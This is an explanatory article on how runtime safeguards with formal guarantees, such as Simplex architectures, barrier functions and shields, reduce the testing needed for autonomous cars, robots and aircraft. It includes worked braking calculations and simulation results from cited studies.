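# How Runtime Safeguards with Guarantees Reduce the Testing of Autonomous Systems

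## Why can an autonomous system not be tested in every scenario?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts with little or no human supervision. Self-driving cars are the best-known example; others include delivery robots, drones, underwater vehicles and aircraft autopilots. Many of these systems now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than explicit design. In a car, a learned component typically uses camera images to list the vehicles and people nearby, and in some cars it also steers and brakes. Before the car goes on the road, its makers need some reason to believe that it will not hurt anyone, and testing is the obvious way to find one.

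Testers try out the system in scenarios, each of which is a specified course of events with its starting conditions and surroundings. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) divides a scenario into a static part (the road layout, the signs and the number of other vehicles) and a dynamic part (the position and speed of everything that moves, at each step). The tester chooses the car's starting state and the movements of everything else. The car responds on its own, and a checking procedure called an oracle then returns a pass or a fail for each property of interest.

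*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail in scenarios. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". A logical scenario gives each parameter a range and a distribution. A concrete scenario gives each parameter a value, and only this kind can run on a track or in a simulator.

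An autonomous car is meant to operate only under conditions that its makers specify, such as dry city streets with a 50 km/h limit. These conditions are the car's operational design domain. The test space is the set of all scenarios that would have to be tested to support a given claim, for example that the car never hits a pedestrian inside that domain.

### How the test space grows

Eight parameters give a reasonable first description of the scenario with the pedestrian and the van: the speed of the car, the speed of the pedestrian, the distance at which the pedestrian appears, the gap between van and lane, the light, the rain, the grip of the road and the pedestrian's height. With five levels for each parameter, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. At one minute per run on a closed track, testing them all would take about nine months without a break. A second pedestrian adds three more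 parameters: position, speed and the moment of stepping out. These multiply the total by 125, to nearly 49 million runs, which would take some 93 years. All these runs cover a single functional scenario, and with only five levels for the car's speed, they skip most of the speeds at which people drive.

Combinatorial testing needs fewer runs on the same grid. It includes every combination of levels for any two parameters, rather than for all eight. There are 28 pairs of parameters with 25 combinations of levels each, or 700 in all. Each run includes 28 of these combinations, so fifty well-chosen runs are enough to include every one. *Autonomous Systems Assurance* (2016), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the institute's work on combinatorial measures of how much of the input space a set of tests covers. It calls the existing statistical and structural measures "terribly inadequate"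 for many of the problems that autonomous systems raise.

The saving assumes that failures come from two or three parameters acting together. This may not hold, because, as Hodge and colleagues point out, an obstacle in a certain place may be a hazard only if other obstacles are also in certain places. Tests that cover all pairs can miss such an arrangement. Any grid, full or thinned, also leaves out the values between its levels.

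Driving random routes does not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues point out that the ten built-in maps of Carla, a widely used driving simulator, contain two roundabouts in total, so random driving will hardly ever test one. They also cite an analysis of 330 scenarios produced by an automatic test generator. Of these, 52 ended in accidents, but they covered only four distinct situations. The other 48 differed only in objects that did not affect how the car should drive.

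### How many passes would be enough?

If running every scenario is out of the question, the tester can draw a sample and reason from it. Suppose the scenarios come up at random, in the proportions in which the car will meet them in service, and suppose the car fails each one with the same small probability p, independently of the rest. It then passes one scenario with probability 1 − p, and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A long run of passes counts against a high failure rate because a bad car would probably have failed somewhere along the way. To claim with confidence C that the failure rate is no higher than p, the tester needs a run so long that a car with failure rate p would survive it with a chance of only 1 − C. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

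n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For a failure rate of one in a million and 95% confidence, the top of the fraction is ln 0.05, about −3.0, and the bottom is almost exactly −0.000001. Dividing them gives about 3 million tests, all of which the car must pass. At this level of confidence, the formula is roughly 3/p, where p is the failure rate, so a rate ten times lower requires ten times as many tests. If the car fails once, supporting the same claim takes about 4.7 million tests in total.

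The formula does not depend on the size of the test space, so sampling could replace exhaustive testing if certain conditions hold. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists them: the tests must be a random draw from the real pattern of use, the test set-up must reproduce the real environment, the oracle must judge correctly, and the future must resemble the past. A large developer can do three million simulated runs, but it is much harder to show that those runs have the same mix of situations, sensor noise and human behaviour as the real road.

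Driving on real roads gives the right mix of situations, but it takes too long. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applied the formula with each mile as one test. People driving in the United States in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise needs about 96 deaths. When the report came out, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

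Fleets have grown since, so the test could now take less than 12.5 years. The 275 million miles do not depend on fleet size, only on the death rate and the level of confidence. That figure applies to deaths. Reported injuries are about seventy times as common, and Kalra and Paddock found that a few million failure-free miles could support a claim about them.

Aviation works with much lower failure rates. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no feasible amount of testing can demonstrate such rates. Their example is a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means an average of ten billion hours to failure. Seeing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy under test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

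Repairing the bugs found in testing lowers a program's failure rate, but reaching the required rate this way can take far too long. Butler and Finelli projected the trend in data from an earlier experiment, where one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend held, the program would reach the required rate after 23 repairs. But finding the last of those 23 bugs would alone take about 340,000 years of running, because a bug that rare almost never causes a failure. They make an exception for slow systems that run quickly on the test bench. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can try an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 1.3 years, but this exception does not cover a car that reacts to its sensors many times a second.

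Regulators still certify airliners to about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that this is possible because tests are only part of the evidence. Engineers also examine how the system works and how it was built, which gives them justified confidence that it contains few or no faults. A feasible amount of testing can then confirm that confidence. This approach is largely unavailable for learned components, because their inner workings are produced by training and are too opaque for an engineer to inspect and explain why the component will behave well.

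### When a pass does not carry over

Engineers also save tests by inferring how a system will behave in untested cases from how it behaved in tested ones. A bridge that holds forty tonnes will hold thirty, so nobody tests it at thirty. Examiners make a similar inference about people, who get a driving licence after a short road test. RAND noted in later testimony that such a test could show that an autonomous vehicle has basic driving skills but could not assess its safety performance.

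It is risky to assume that a learned controller that passes a hard scenario will also pass easier ones. Training fits the controller's outputs to a large set of examples, but it does not ensure that the controller responds at least as well in an easier scenario as in a harder one. A slightly different angle, or one more car in view, can make the controller choose a different manoeuvre, so passing one scenario is weak evidence that it will pass a similar one.

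Li and colleagues looked for this effect in eight open autopilots. Four were modular, with separate parts for perceiving, planning and controlling (Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL). The other four were end-to-end AI systems, in which training shapes the whole path from sensors to driving (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive). The four types of scenario were merging at a yield sign, changing lanes, crossing an intersection with yield signs, and crossing one with traffic lights.

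In each type of scenario, the car has to get past a point of conflict. A second vehicle approaches that point at the speed limit, and a third stands still a little way beyond it. The car can wait, or it can go first if it has time to clear the point and room to stop behind the stationary vehicle. From the car's acceleration and braking, the researchers estimated the hardest case in which it can still safely go first, which is the one with the shortest distances to the other two vehicles. They then ran cases with those vehicles nearer and farther away.

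They looked for two properties. The first is rationality: an autopilot is rational if passing a critical test implies passing every less critical one. One test is more critical than another if every way of driving that is safe in the harder test is also safe in the easier one. Five of the eight autopilots, Apollo and all four end-to-end systems, lacked this property because they passed a hard case and then failed on safety in an easier one. Where such failures occurred, they made up between 1.7% and 7.3% of the test cases for that scenario type. In another trial, LMDrive merged correctly ahead of a vehicle 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added a second vehicle behind the first, at 45 metres, LMDrive stopped and waited for both, although the extra vehicle should have made no difference. Waiting was safe here, but a tester who had seen only the first run would have predicted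 the wrong manoeuvre.

The second property is determinacy. If an autopilot completes a manoeuvre from some starting state, it should behave the same way when it starts from any state along that manoeuvre. All eight autopilots lacked determinacy when accelerating, and all but LGSVL lacked it when braking. Apollo needs 26.0 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second if it starts braking at that speed than if it has already slowed to it while braking from 30. For Autoware, the difference is 22.1 metres. In the worst case, Carla started at 5.0 metres per second and crossed an intersection safely ahead of an approaching vehicle. The researchers then restarted it from a state it had passed through 2.7 metres into the same manoeuvre, with the approaching vehicle where it had been at that moment. This time, Carla accelerated less and collided with the vehicle.

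These are open autopilots, and a commercial one may do better. Some of the gap may also come from the controller's memory, since when the car is already braking, the controller can have a plan that it lacks after a fresh start. That would explain the result but would not make testing easier. Where both properties hold, Li and colleagues show that a few tests near the boundary can represent a whole region of the test space. They argue that without determinacy, even braking before a stationary obstacle may require infinitely many tests. They want developers to design autopilots for both properties, though they find it hard to see how anyone could guarantee rationality by design in an end-to-end system.

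### The safeguard and the claim made for it

Developers can also avoid a test by proving its outcome. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) describes formal methods as a way to verify that software has a property without testing for it, but only for software of limited size. A safeguard is a mechanism that monitors an autonomous system while it runs and can override it, for instance by braking at the last moment that still prevents a collision. The safeguard is simple enough for a proof, so the large, capable program that normally drives the car, called the primary controller, can remain unproven. The proof yields a guarantee, which is a statement of what the safeguard achieves whenever its premises hold. A typical premise is a minimum braking force. Engineers also call such mechanisms runtime assurance,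 safety filters, shields or guards.

A guarantee of this kind can reduce the number of scenarios to test, because a scenario covered by the proof need not be tested for the property proved, however erratic the primary controller may be. The proof's premises still need evidence, so testers can focus on those. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes in general terms how formal analysis identifies the boundaries and assumptions that call for experiment, so that testers can concentrate on them instead of sampling all behaviour evenly. A safeguard may also make the remaining tests more productive. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) makes this case for spacecraft, where test windows are short. A safeguard that corrects the system near a limit without ending the run lets testers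 gather data close to that limit, where the data are most useful.

The claim covers only the property proved, which is usually safety and not success at the task. Li and colleagues warn that testing safety alone can hide failures such as a car that avoids collisions by never moving. In their lane-change scenarios, Autoware, MILE and Transfuser did not move forward at all, and Apollo waited unnecessarily in 12.7% of its merging cases.

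A safeguard that intervenes too readily can prevent a car that would otherwise have driven well from completing its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore measures safety and mission completion separately. Its simulated cars have checkpoints to reach, regions to avoid and a limited budget for the trip, while a faulty planner issues bad commands. The experiment has 108 runs for each of six configurations, with and without safeguards. It records how often the car entered a forbidden region, how often a safeguard rejected a sound command, and whether the car completed its mission. A proof that the car will not collide does not show that it will complete its mission, so that must still be tested.

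## How does a safeguard work, and what does it guarantee?

The best-known safeguard design is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. It has four parts. The primary controller may be a neural network, a complicated planning program or a person. The backup controller does something simpler, such as braking in a straight line. A monitor tracks the state of the system, which for a car includes the position and speed of the car and of whatever is nearby. A switching rule decides which controller's commands reach the engine and the brakes.

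*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares a safeguard to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in. Only the backup controller, the monitor and the switching rule need a proof.

The safeguard repeats the same cycle many times a second. The primary controller proposes a command, and the monitor calculates where that command could take the system before the next check. If the backup controller could still keep the system safe from there, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

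### Why switching in time is enough

A safeguard must act while the system can still avoid breaking a safety rule. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. They therefore distinguish the states that currently break no safety rule from a smaller set of states from which the system can obey the rules indefinitely. For a system with a backup controller, this smaller set is called the recoverable set and consists of the states from which the backup controller can still keep the system safe.

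Once the backup controller takes over, the system stays in the recoverable set. If the controller can keep a car safe from one state, it can also keep it safe from every later state on the same course, because it only has to continue the same maneuver.

Suppose the car starts inside the recoverable set. At the first check, the monitor lets the proposed command through only if it can verify that the car will stay safe until the next check and will still be in the set at that point. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over and keeps the car in the set. Either way, the car is in the recoverable set at the second check, and the same reasoning applies to every later check.

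This argument holds however the primary controller chooses its commands, even if the controller is badly trained or broken. It does require that the controller cannot interfere with the safeguard itself, for instance by crashing a computer they share.

### A car approaching an obstacle

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The safeguard needs up to half a second to take effect, which includes the wait for the next check, the calculation and the response of the brakes. During that time, the primary controller may do the worst thing possible and accelerate at 2 m/s². The brakes then slow the car at 6 m/s². With v for the speed, t for the delay, a for the acceleration and b for the braking, the car needs a distance of

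d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b.

The first two terms come to 10.25 metres, the distance the car covers during the delay while its speed rises to 21 m/s. The last term, the braking distance from 21 m/s, is 36.75 metres. The total is 47 metres, so the safeguard must start to intervene while the obstacle is at least that far away.

If the brakes are already on, the car needs only v²/12 metres to stop, or 33.3 metres at 20 m/s. The recoverable set is therefore every combination of speed and distance in which the distance is at least v²/12. The switching rule adds a margin for the distance the car could cover, and the speed it could gain, before the brakes take hold.

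This calculation assumes that its numbers and the sensor readings are all correct. The table shows how much distance the car would need if one of these assumptions failed and the others held.

| Premise | Example of a failure | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| The car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | A wet road allows only 4 m/s² | 65 m |
| The delay is at most 0.5 s | The delay is 1 s | 61 m |
| The car gains speed at no more than 2 m/s² | It accelerates at 4 m/s² | 51 m |
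| The measured speed is correct | The true speed is 22 m/s | 55 m |
| The measured distance is correct | The obstacle is 3 m closer than measured | 50 m, as measured |
| The obstacle stands still | It approaches at 5 m/s | 67 m |

On the wet road, a car that starts its intervention at 47 metres hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h. The proof is still correct, but it does not apply to this road. An engineer can use wet-road conditions in the formula and start the intervention at 65 metres instead, but the car will then also intervene earlier on dry days. The proof also depends on the premise that the sensors detect the obstacle, which is harder to justify when a learned component does the detecting.

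The same formula forms part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a rule for following distances. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) uses the rule as an example. When the obstacle is a moving vehicle, the rule subtracts that vehicle's own stopping distance. If the vehicle is also travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at no more than 8 m/s², it needs at least 25 metres to stop, so a gap of 22 metres is enough. This shorter gap depends on the added assumption that the vehicle ahead cannot brake harder than 8 m/s².

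### Finding the recoverable set

A single formula describes the recoverable set for a car on a straight road, but no such formula is known for most machines. Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to manage without one.

Engineers can compute the set in advance and store it. This leaves little work for the monitor, but the computation can become intractable as the number of variables grows. The methods also tend to find only part of the true set, so the safeguard intervenes earlier than necessary.

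Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre at each check and see whether it ends in a state known to be safe indefinitely. A car may end up standing still in a safe place, a fixed-wing aircraft flying in a circle it can maintain, and a spacecraft in a safe orbit. This method needs only a small set of safe end states. However, the simulation checks the manoeuvre only at separate moments, so a strict proof needs an extra margin to cover the gaps. It also follows a single course of events, from which the real machine may drift.

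Online reachability accounts for this drift. The monitor calculates a set containing every state the system could reach, rather than a single course, given stated limits on sensor error, disturbances and differences between the model and the machine. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes a switching test of this kind with two conditions. Every state the system can reach before the next check must be safe, and every state it could be in at that check must be recoverable. The second condition matters because a car that is predicted not to collide within one second may still be unable to avoid a collision in the next.

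Musau and colleagues use online reachability on a one-tenth-scale racing car. The monitor computes the set of positions the car could reach under the primary controller's command, and switches away from that controller if the set touches an obstacle or the set predicted for another car. The guarantee also depends on the assumption that the other car will keep its speed and direction over the short prediction period, which is false if its driver swerves.

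The designer has to prove that the calculated set leaves nothing out and that the calculation finishes in time. Both can take a lot of effort. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) points out that the enclosing sets accumulate error as the prediction goes on. They grow larger than the true set, so the safeguard overrides commands that were safe.

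### Limiting the command with a barrier function

A Simplex safeguard either passes a command on or replaces it completely. A control barrier function allows a smaller correction. This function, h, assigns each state x a number that is positive inside the chosen safe set and zero on its boundary. For the car travelling at speed v with an obstacle d metres ahead, a suitable function is h = d − v²/12.

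The method usually assumes a model in which the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u. Here f is the change that happens by itself, u is the command, and g describes the command's effect. The safeguard accepts only commands that satisfy

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The first two terms add up to the rate at which h changes under the command u. The function α rises with h and equals zero when h is zero. The inequality therefore lets h fall quickly when the system is far from the boundary, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all at the boundary. If h starts above zero, it can never become negative.

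In the example, h changes at the rate −v(1 + u/6), where u is the car's acceleration. With the simplest choice, α(h) = h, the inequality becomes u ≤ 6(h/v − 1). At 20 m/s and 60 metres from the obstacle, the car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². At 53 metres it may no longer accelerate. At 43 metres it must brake at 3 m/s² or more, and at 33 metres it must brake at the full 6 m/s². These figures leave out the half-second delay, which would require a further margin. Within these limits, the safeguard picks the command closest to the one the primary controller proposed.

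The designer must prove that in every state in the safe set, the machine can carry out at least one command that satisfies the inequality. For this car, full braking is always such a command. With several rules, there may be no such command. For example, one rule may require hard braking for an obstacle while another forbids it because a lorry is close behind. Hobbs and colleagues call finding a large enough safe set the key challenge of the method, and recommend having a backup controller ready in case the calculation finds no permitted command.

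### Shields built from temporal logic

Some safety rules concern the order of events. For example, a train whose doors have opened must not move until they have closed. Temporal logic expresses such rules precisely, using operators such as "always" and "until". Phan and colleagues use it for the rule that a rover must never run out of power. They write this as G(B > 0), where G means "always" and B is the battery level.

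A shield is a safeguard that a program builds from such a rule and a simplified model with a finite number of states. (Hobbs and colleagues note that researchers in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error, also use the word for any safeguard that operates during training.) The program first deletes every state that breaks the rule. It then deletes every state in which every available action could lead to a deleted state, and repeats this step until there are no more to delete. The remaining states form the recoverable set, and the shield blocks any action that could lead out of it.

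Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with a charger at one end. It uses one unit of charge at each step, whether it moves one metre or waits, and its battery must never be empty away from the charger. The program first deletes all states in which the battery is empty away from the charger. It then deletes the state with one unit left at two metres, because every action from there empties the battery before the robot reaches the charger. Next it deletes the state with two units left at three metres, and so on. In the remaining states, the robot has at least as many units of charge as metres to the charger. The shield then blocks any step that would break this condition.

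A program can build the shield and its proof, but the designer still has to show that the simplified model includes everything the real system can do. If a real robot sometimes slips and uses two units for one metre, the proof does not cover it.

### Checking the backup plan at run time

The traditional Simplex design requires a backup controller that engineers have proved safe in advance. This excludes some of the most capable controllers, such as neural networks and programs that repeatedly optimise a plan for the next few seconds. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by checking each backup plan before the system depends on it.

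The system stores a plan that the monitor has found to be safe indefinitely. At each step, the primary controller proposes a command, and the backup controller builds a plan that begins with it. If the monitor finds the new plan safe, the system carries out its first command and stores the rest. If the new plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the system carries out the next command from the stored plan. The system always has a safe plan because it replaces the stored one only with a plan that has passed the check. The proof assumes a safe initial plan, a correct monitor and an accurate model, but it doesn't require either controller to be reliable.

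Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in two simulations. In the first, robots stood evenly spaced on a circle, and each had to reach the opposite side. The researchers weakened both controllers by cutting short their calculations. The monitor accepted a plan only if the robots stayed far enough apart throughout and then moved off on straight lines that did not cross. With seven robots, the backup controller produced an unsafe plan at the eleventh step, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. With twelve, the monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times, yet every robot reached its target. The smallest gap between robots was 1.724 units, against a required 1.7.

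The researchers also tried online reachability on the seven-robot case, to allow for errors in the sensors or the model. A laptop calculated the possible positions in about two milliseconds or less, well within the robots' time step of 0.3 seconds.

The second simulation used F-16 fighter aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle from evenly spaced points. Their primary controllers flew them straight across, which would have caused a collision in the middle. The backup controller consisted of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that was designed for two aircraft. The first stored plan had every aircraft fly in clockwise circles for ever.

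With three aircraft, the neural networks on their own let two come within 175 feet of each other, well inside the 500-foot threshold for a near collision. Black-Box Simplex was set to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart, and they never came closer than 1,602. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but Black-Box Simplex changed the aircraft's courses less because it let them pass at 1,600 feet, while the neural networks kept them at least 5,342 feet apart. With fifteen, the neural networks caused a collision. Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart, and without being programmed to, they fell into a pattern like traffic on a roundabout.

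These results support the logic of the design better than its use in flight. The monitor in the F-16 study used the same model that moved the aircraft, so its predictions were as good as they could be. Speed is also a difficulty, because the system chose new commands every two seconds and the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If the laptop simulated fifteen aircraft one after another, it could look only about seven seconds ahead in those two seconds. If it ran out of time, the stored plan would take over and keep the aircraft safe, but they might circle instead of reaching their destinations.

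### Several safeguards in one machine

A robot often has controllers at several levels, such as one that chooses destinations and another that steers. Phan and colleagues show why giving each controller its own safeguard may not be enough. Their rover must visit a list of targets without a map, while avoiding obstacles and keeping enough power to move. When its battery runs low, the safeguard on the mission planner sends it back to the last power station. This works only if the steering controller takes a route that the remaining charge can cover, and the normal steering controller is not guaranteed to do so.

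Their component-based Simplex architecture gives each part a contract that states what it assumes about the other parts and what it guarantees in return. When the mission planner switches to its backup, the steering must switch at the same moment to a controller that retraces the outward path. The planner's rule can then rely on the return trip costing no more than the trip out, plus a stated margin for error. The rover turns back when its charge is no greater than the sum of the following:

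- the most energy it could use before the next check
- the energy to cover that same stretch on the way back
- the energy to turn around
- the energy it has used since the last station, plus the margin for error

The engineers can prove the guarantee for the whole rover from the contracts, without analysing every combination of controllers. With n safeguards that can each be on or off, there would be 2ⁿ combinations.

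In the simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 of its 100 units of charge and reached the station with 0.07. The researchers had set the margin for error to zero because the simulated rover made no errors. A return trip that used 0.3% more energy would have left it stranded. Their proof also assumes that the rover can stop instantly and that obstacles do not move, so a real rover would need wider margins and a slightly different proof.

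### What else a guarantee can cover

The guarantees so far have been about safety, meaning that the system never enters a forbidden state. Nigam and Talcott add guarantees about response time and returning control to the primary controller. They sort situations into four risk levels: "safer", "safe", "unsafe" and "bad". For a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, the level depends on how much distance the car has beyond what it needs to stop. The primary controller drives at the "safer" level, and the backup controller takes over at the "safe" level. The situation may then become "unsafe" for a while, but it must never become "bad".

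The response-time guarantee is that the monitor checks often enough to notice a rise in risk. In the strictest version, the risk level changes at most once between consecutive checks. This is hard to prove and sometimes impossible to achieve with the available computing time, so Nigam and Talcott also define weaker versions. One allows the monitor to miss brief changes to a neighbouring level, but not a rise of two levels.

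Returning control is guaranteed if the backup controller always brings the system back to the "safer" level within a set time, without passing through "bad". A safety proof alone does not establish this, because a backup controller that keeps the car stopped forever is also safe. Under their first definitions for the pedestrian crossing, Nigam and Talcott found it hard to prove that a nearly stationary car had returned to "safer", because the distances that separate the four levels shrink towards zero as the car slows down. They solved this by counting any sufficiently slow or distant car as "safer".

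None of these guarantees ensures that the system performs its task. A safeguard that kept the brakes on whenever the engine was running would satisfy the safety proof, but the car would be useless. Musau and colleagues likewise note that a Simplex rule that always selects the backup controller is easy to design and safe, but unsatisfactory.

Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. Under this theorem, the primary controller keeps control at every step if three conditions hold. Each of its commands must leave some safe plan available, the backup controller must find such a plan whenever one exists, and the monitor must accept every safe plan. It is hard to show that a neural network used as the backup controller meets the second condition. The theorem describes an ideal safeguard, so developers still have to measure how often a real one overrides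 the primary controller.

A safeguard can sometimes guarantee part of the task as well. Phan and colleagues design one version of their rover to visit all its targets within a prescribed time. The time limit is essential because a Simplex monitor, which looks ahead only to its next check, can detect when a deadline is in danger but not when a requirement to finish "eventually" has failed.

### Needless interventions and rapid switching

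An override is a needless intervention if the primary controller would have stayed safe without it. Worst-case premises make some of these unavoidable. In the braking example, suppose the primary controller would have braked at 5 m/s² from a distance of 45 metres, stopping the car five metres short of the obstacle. The safeguard still takes over at 47 metres, because the controller might have accelerated instead. If the monitor can rely on the car to hold its speed during the half-second delay, it can wait until 43 metres, and this override doesn't happen. This adds the premise that the car follows its commands.

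Needless interventions can also undermine safety. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot in a study of the system thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The system's designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". To find out what counts as interference, a 1995 study had pilots dive towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start a recovery when they felt they had to. The results showed that the system does not disturb an alert pilot if it acts less than 1.5 seconds before recovery becomes impossible.

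Rapid switching occurs when the system hovers at the edge of the recoverable set. The backup controller brakes, the car gets back inside the limit, the primary controller accelerates again, and the cycle repeats. This wears out the machinery and is unpleasant for passengers. A common remedy is to keep the backup controller in charge until the system is well clear of the edge. Another is to blend the two controllers' commands gradually, but Jäger and colleagues warn that the commands can then cancel each other out and that a blend is difficult to prove safe.

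Sources disagree on whether barrier functions prevent a safeguard from switching on and off rapidly. Hobbs and colleagues say they do, because the correction grows smoothly. Jäger and colleagues say small fluctuations near the boundary can still turn the constraint on and off many times a second. Both can be right, because the correction is smooth in the mathematical model, but real sensors add noise.

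In October 2026, Jäger and colleagues proposed using several backup controllers. Their example is a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. One controller drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more situations, while another drives at 1.5 m/s and usually recovers sooner. For each controller, they computed recoverable sets in advance for different path curvatures. At run time, the monitor uses only the sets for the curvatures just ahead, which are less restrictive than a single set that covers every possible bend.

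The primary controller keeps control as long as at least one backup controller could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, the robot may switch only to a backup controller that recovers faster, so it cannot switch back and forth between them. The primary controller regains control only once the robot is inside a smaller region near the path.

In each of 1,000 simulations per arrangement, a fault reversed the primary controller's steering for three seconds. The robot stayed within one metre of the path every time. The safeguard took over at an average of 0.44 metres from the path when both backup controllers were available, and at 0.41 and 0.39 metres when only one was. Having both therefore gave the primary controller slightly more freedom.

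On the real robot, the same rule failed at first. The proof assumed a simplified model of the robot's motion, and when the monitor looked one step of 0.05 seconds ahead, the robot strayed as far as 11 metres from its path. Looking ten steps ahead kept it within the one-metre limit in all 86 interventions with a single backup controller available. With both available, it exceeded the limit in 3 of 43 interventions, by at most 11 centimetres. At fifteen steps, it stayed within the limit in every arrangement. The researchers found these settings by experiment, so the settings do not restore the original guarantee. The researchers suggest adding wheel slip and slow motor response to the model so that a future proof could cover them.

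## Which tests does the guarantee remove, leave or add?

Let P be the property proved, for instance that the car never hits a stationary obstacle, and let A be the set of scenarios in which all the premises hold. The guarantee is that a car with the safeguard has property P in every scenario in A, whatever primary controller it uses.

Suppose a tester runs a scenario from A and the car hits the obstacle. The guarantee rules this out, so the fault must be in the proof, the proof's model of the car, or the safeguard's code. The primary controller can't be the cause, because the guarantee covers every controller, including one that always takes the worst possible action.

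Testers therefore no longer have to search A for the rare combination of light, traffic and road layout that makes a neural network produce a fatal manoeuvre. That search made the test space so large. They may still want to run some tests inside A to catch mistakes in the code or the model. For those tests, they can replace the primary controller with one that accelerates towards every obstacle, which tests the safeguard far harder than ordinary trips would.

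How many tests this removes depends on how much of the operational design domain lies inside A. Even a flawless guarantee for dry, level roads may remove few tests for a car that will operate in a wet, hilly city.

### What still needs testing

Even with a correct proof, testers have to examine:

- whether the premises hold across the operational design domain, for example whether the car still brakes at 6 m/s² with worn tyres, a full load and the worst road surface allowed
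- whether the code matches the proof, including its timing on the car's own computer
- what happens in scenarios outside A, where testers are back to sampling
- properties other than P, such as whether the car reaches its destination, keeps to traffic law and gives a tolerable ride
- handovers between the controllers, and any harm that an intervention causes, such as a hard stop that leads the car behind to crash into it

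A car without a safeguard needs no tests of handovers or interventions, so the safeguard adds these to the programme.

Software tools can partly automate the matching of code to proof. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, to prove that a model of car-following never leads to a collision. It then compiles the model into Python through steps that preserve safety, so the proof also covers the compiled code. If a model has not been proved safe, a crash when its code runs in simulation exposes an error in the model. Measurements are still needed to check whether the model describes a real car.

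A proof about one car may also leave out what happens when several cars meet. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) describe four vehicles that reach a four-way stop together. Each strictly obeys the right-of-way rule, so all four wait for ever. Sifakis and Harel favour safeguards for individual vehicles, but they conclude that simulation and testing remain the only realistic way to validate a whole system of this kind.

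### A smaller grid

The scenario with the pedestrian and the parked van had eight parameters with five levels each, or 390,625 combinations. Suppose a safeguard comes with a proof that the car will not hit the pedestrian, and the proof uses only four of the parameters: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed, the distance at which the pedestrian appears, and the grip of the road. The proof assumes the smallest gap between van and lane in the operational design domain, so the actual gap makes no difference. It does not use light or height, and it accounts for rain only through the grip.

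Testers now need to run 5⁴ = 625 combinations to check that the real car behaves as the model predicts. They can set the other four parameters to any convenient values. At one minute per run, the work takes about ten hours instead of nine months.

Task performance still depends on all eight parameters, because poor light or a tall pedestrian may change what the primary controller decides to do. The full grid for performance tests is therefore as large as before. However, a needless stop causes a delay of seconds, not a death, so testers can accept a much higher failure rate and test a random sample instead. By the formula for failure-free runs, about 300 runs without a needless stop give 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a hundred contains one. For a tolerable rate of one in a million, the same formula gave three million runs.

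The safety grid stays small only if none of the omitted parameters affects a premise of the proof. The proof assumes that the sensors detect the pedestrian within a fixed time. If the car relies on a camera, then light, rain and height all affect whether that premise is true. Adding these three parameters brings the grid to 5⁷ = 78,125 combinations, which is a fifth of the full grid but 125 times as many runs as the proof seemed to require.

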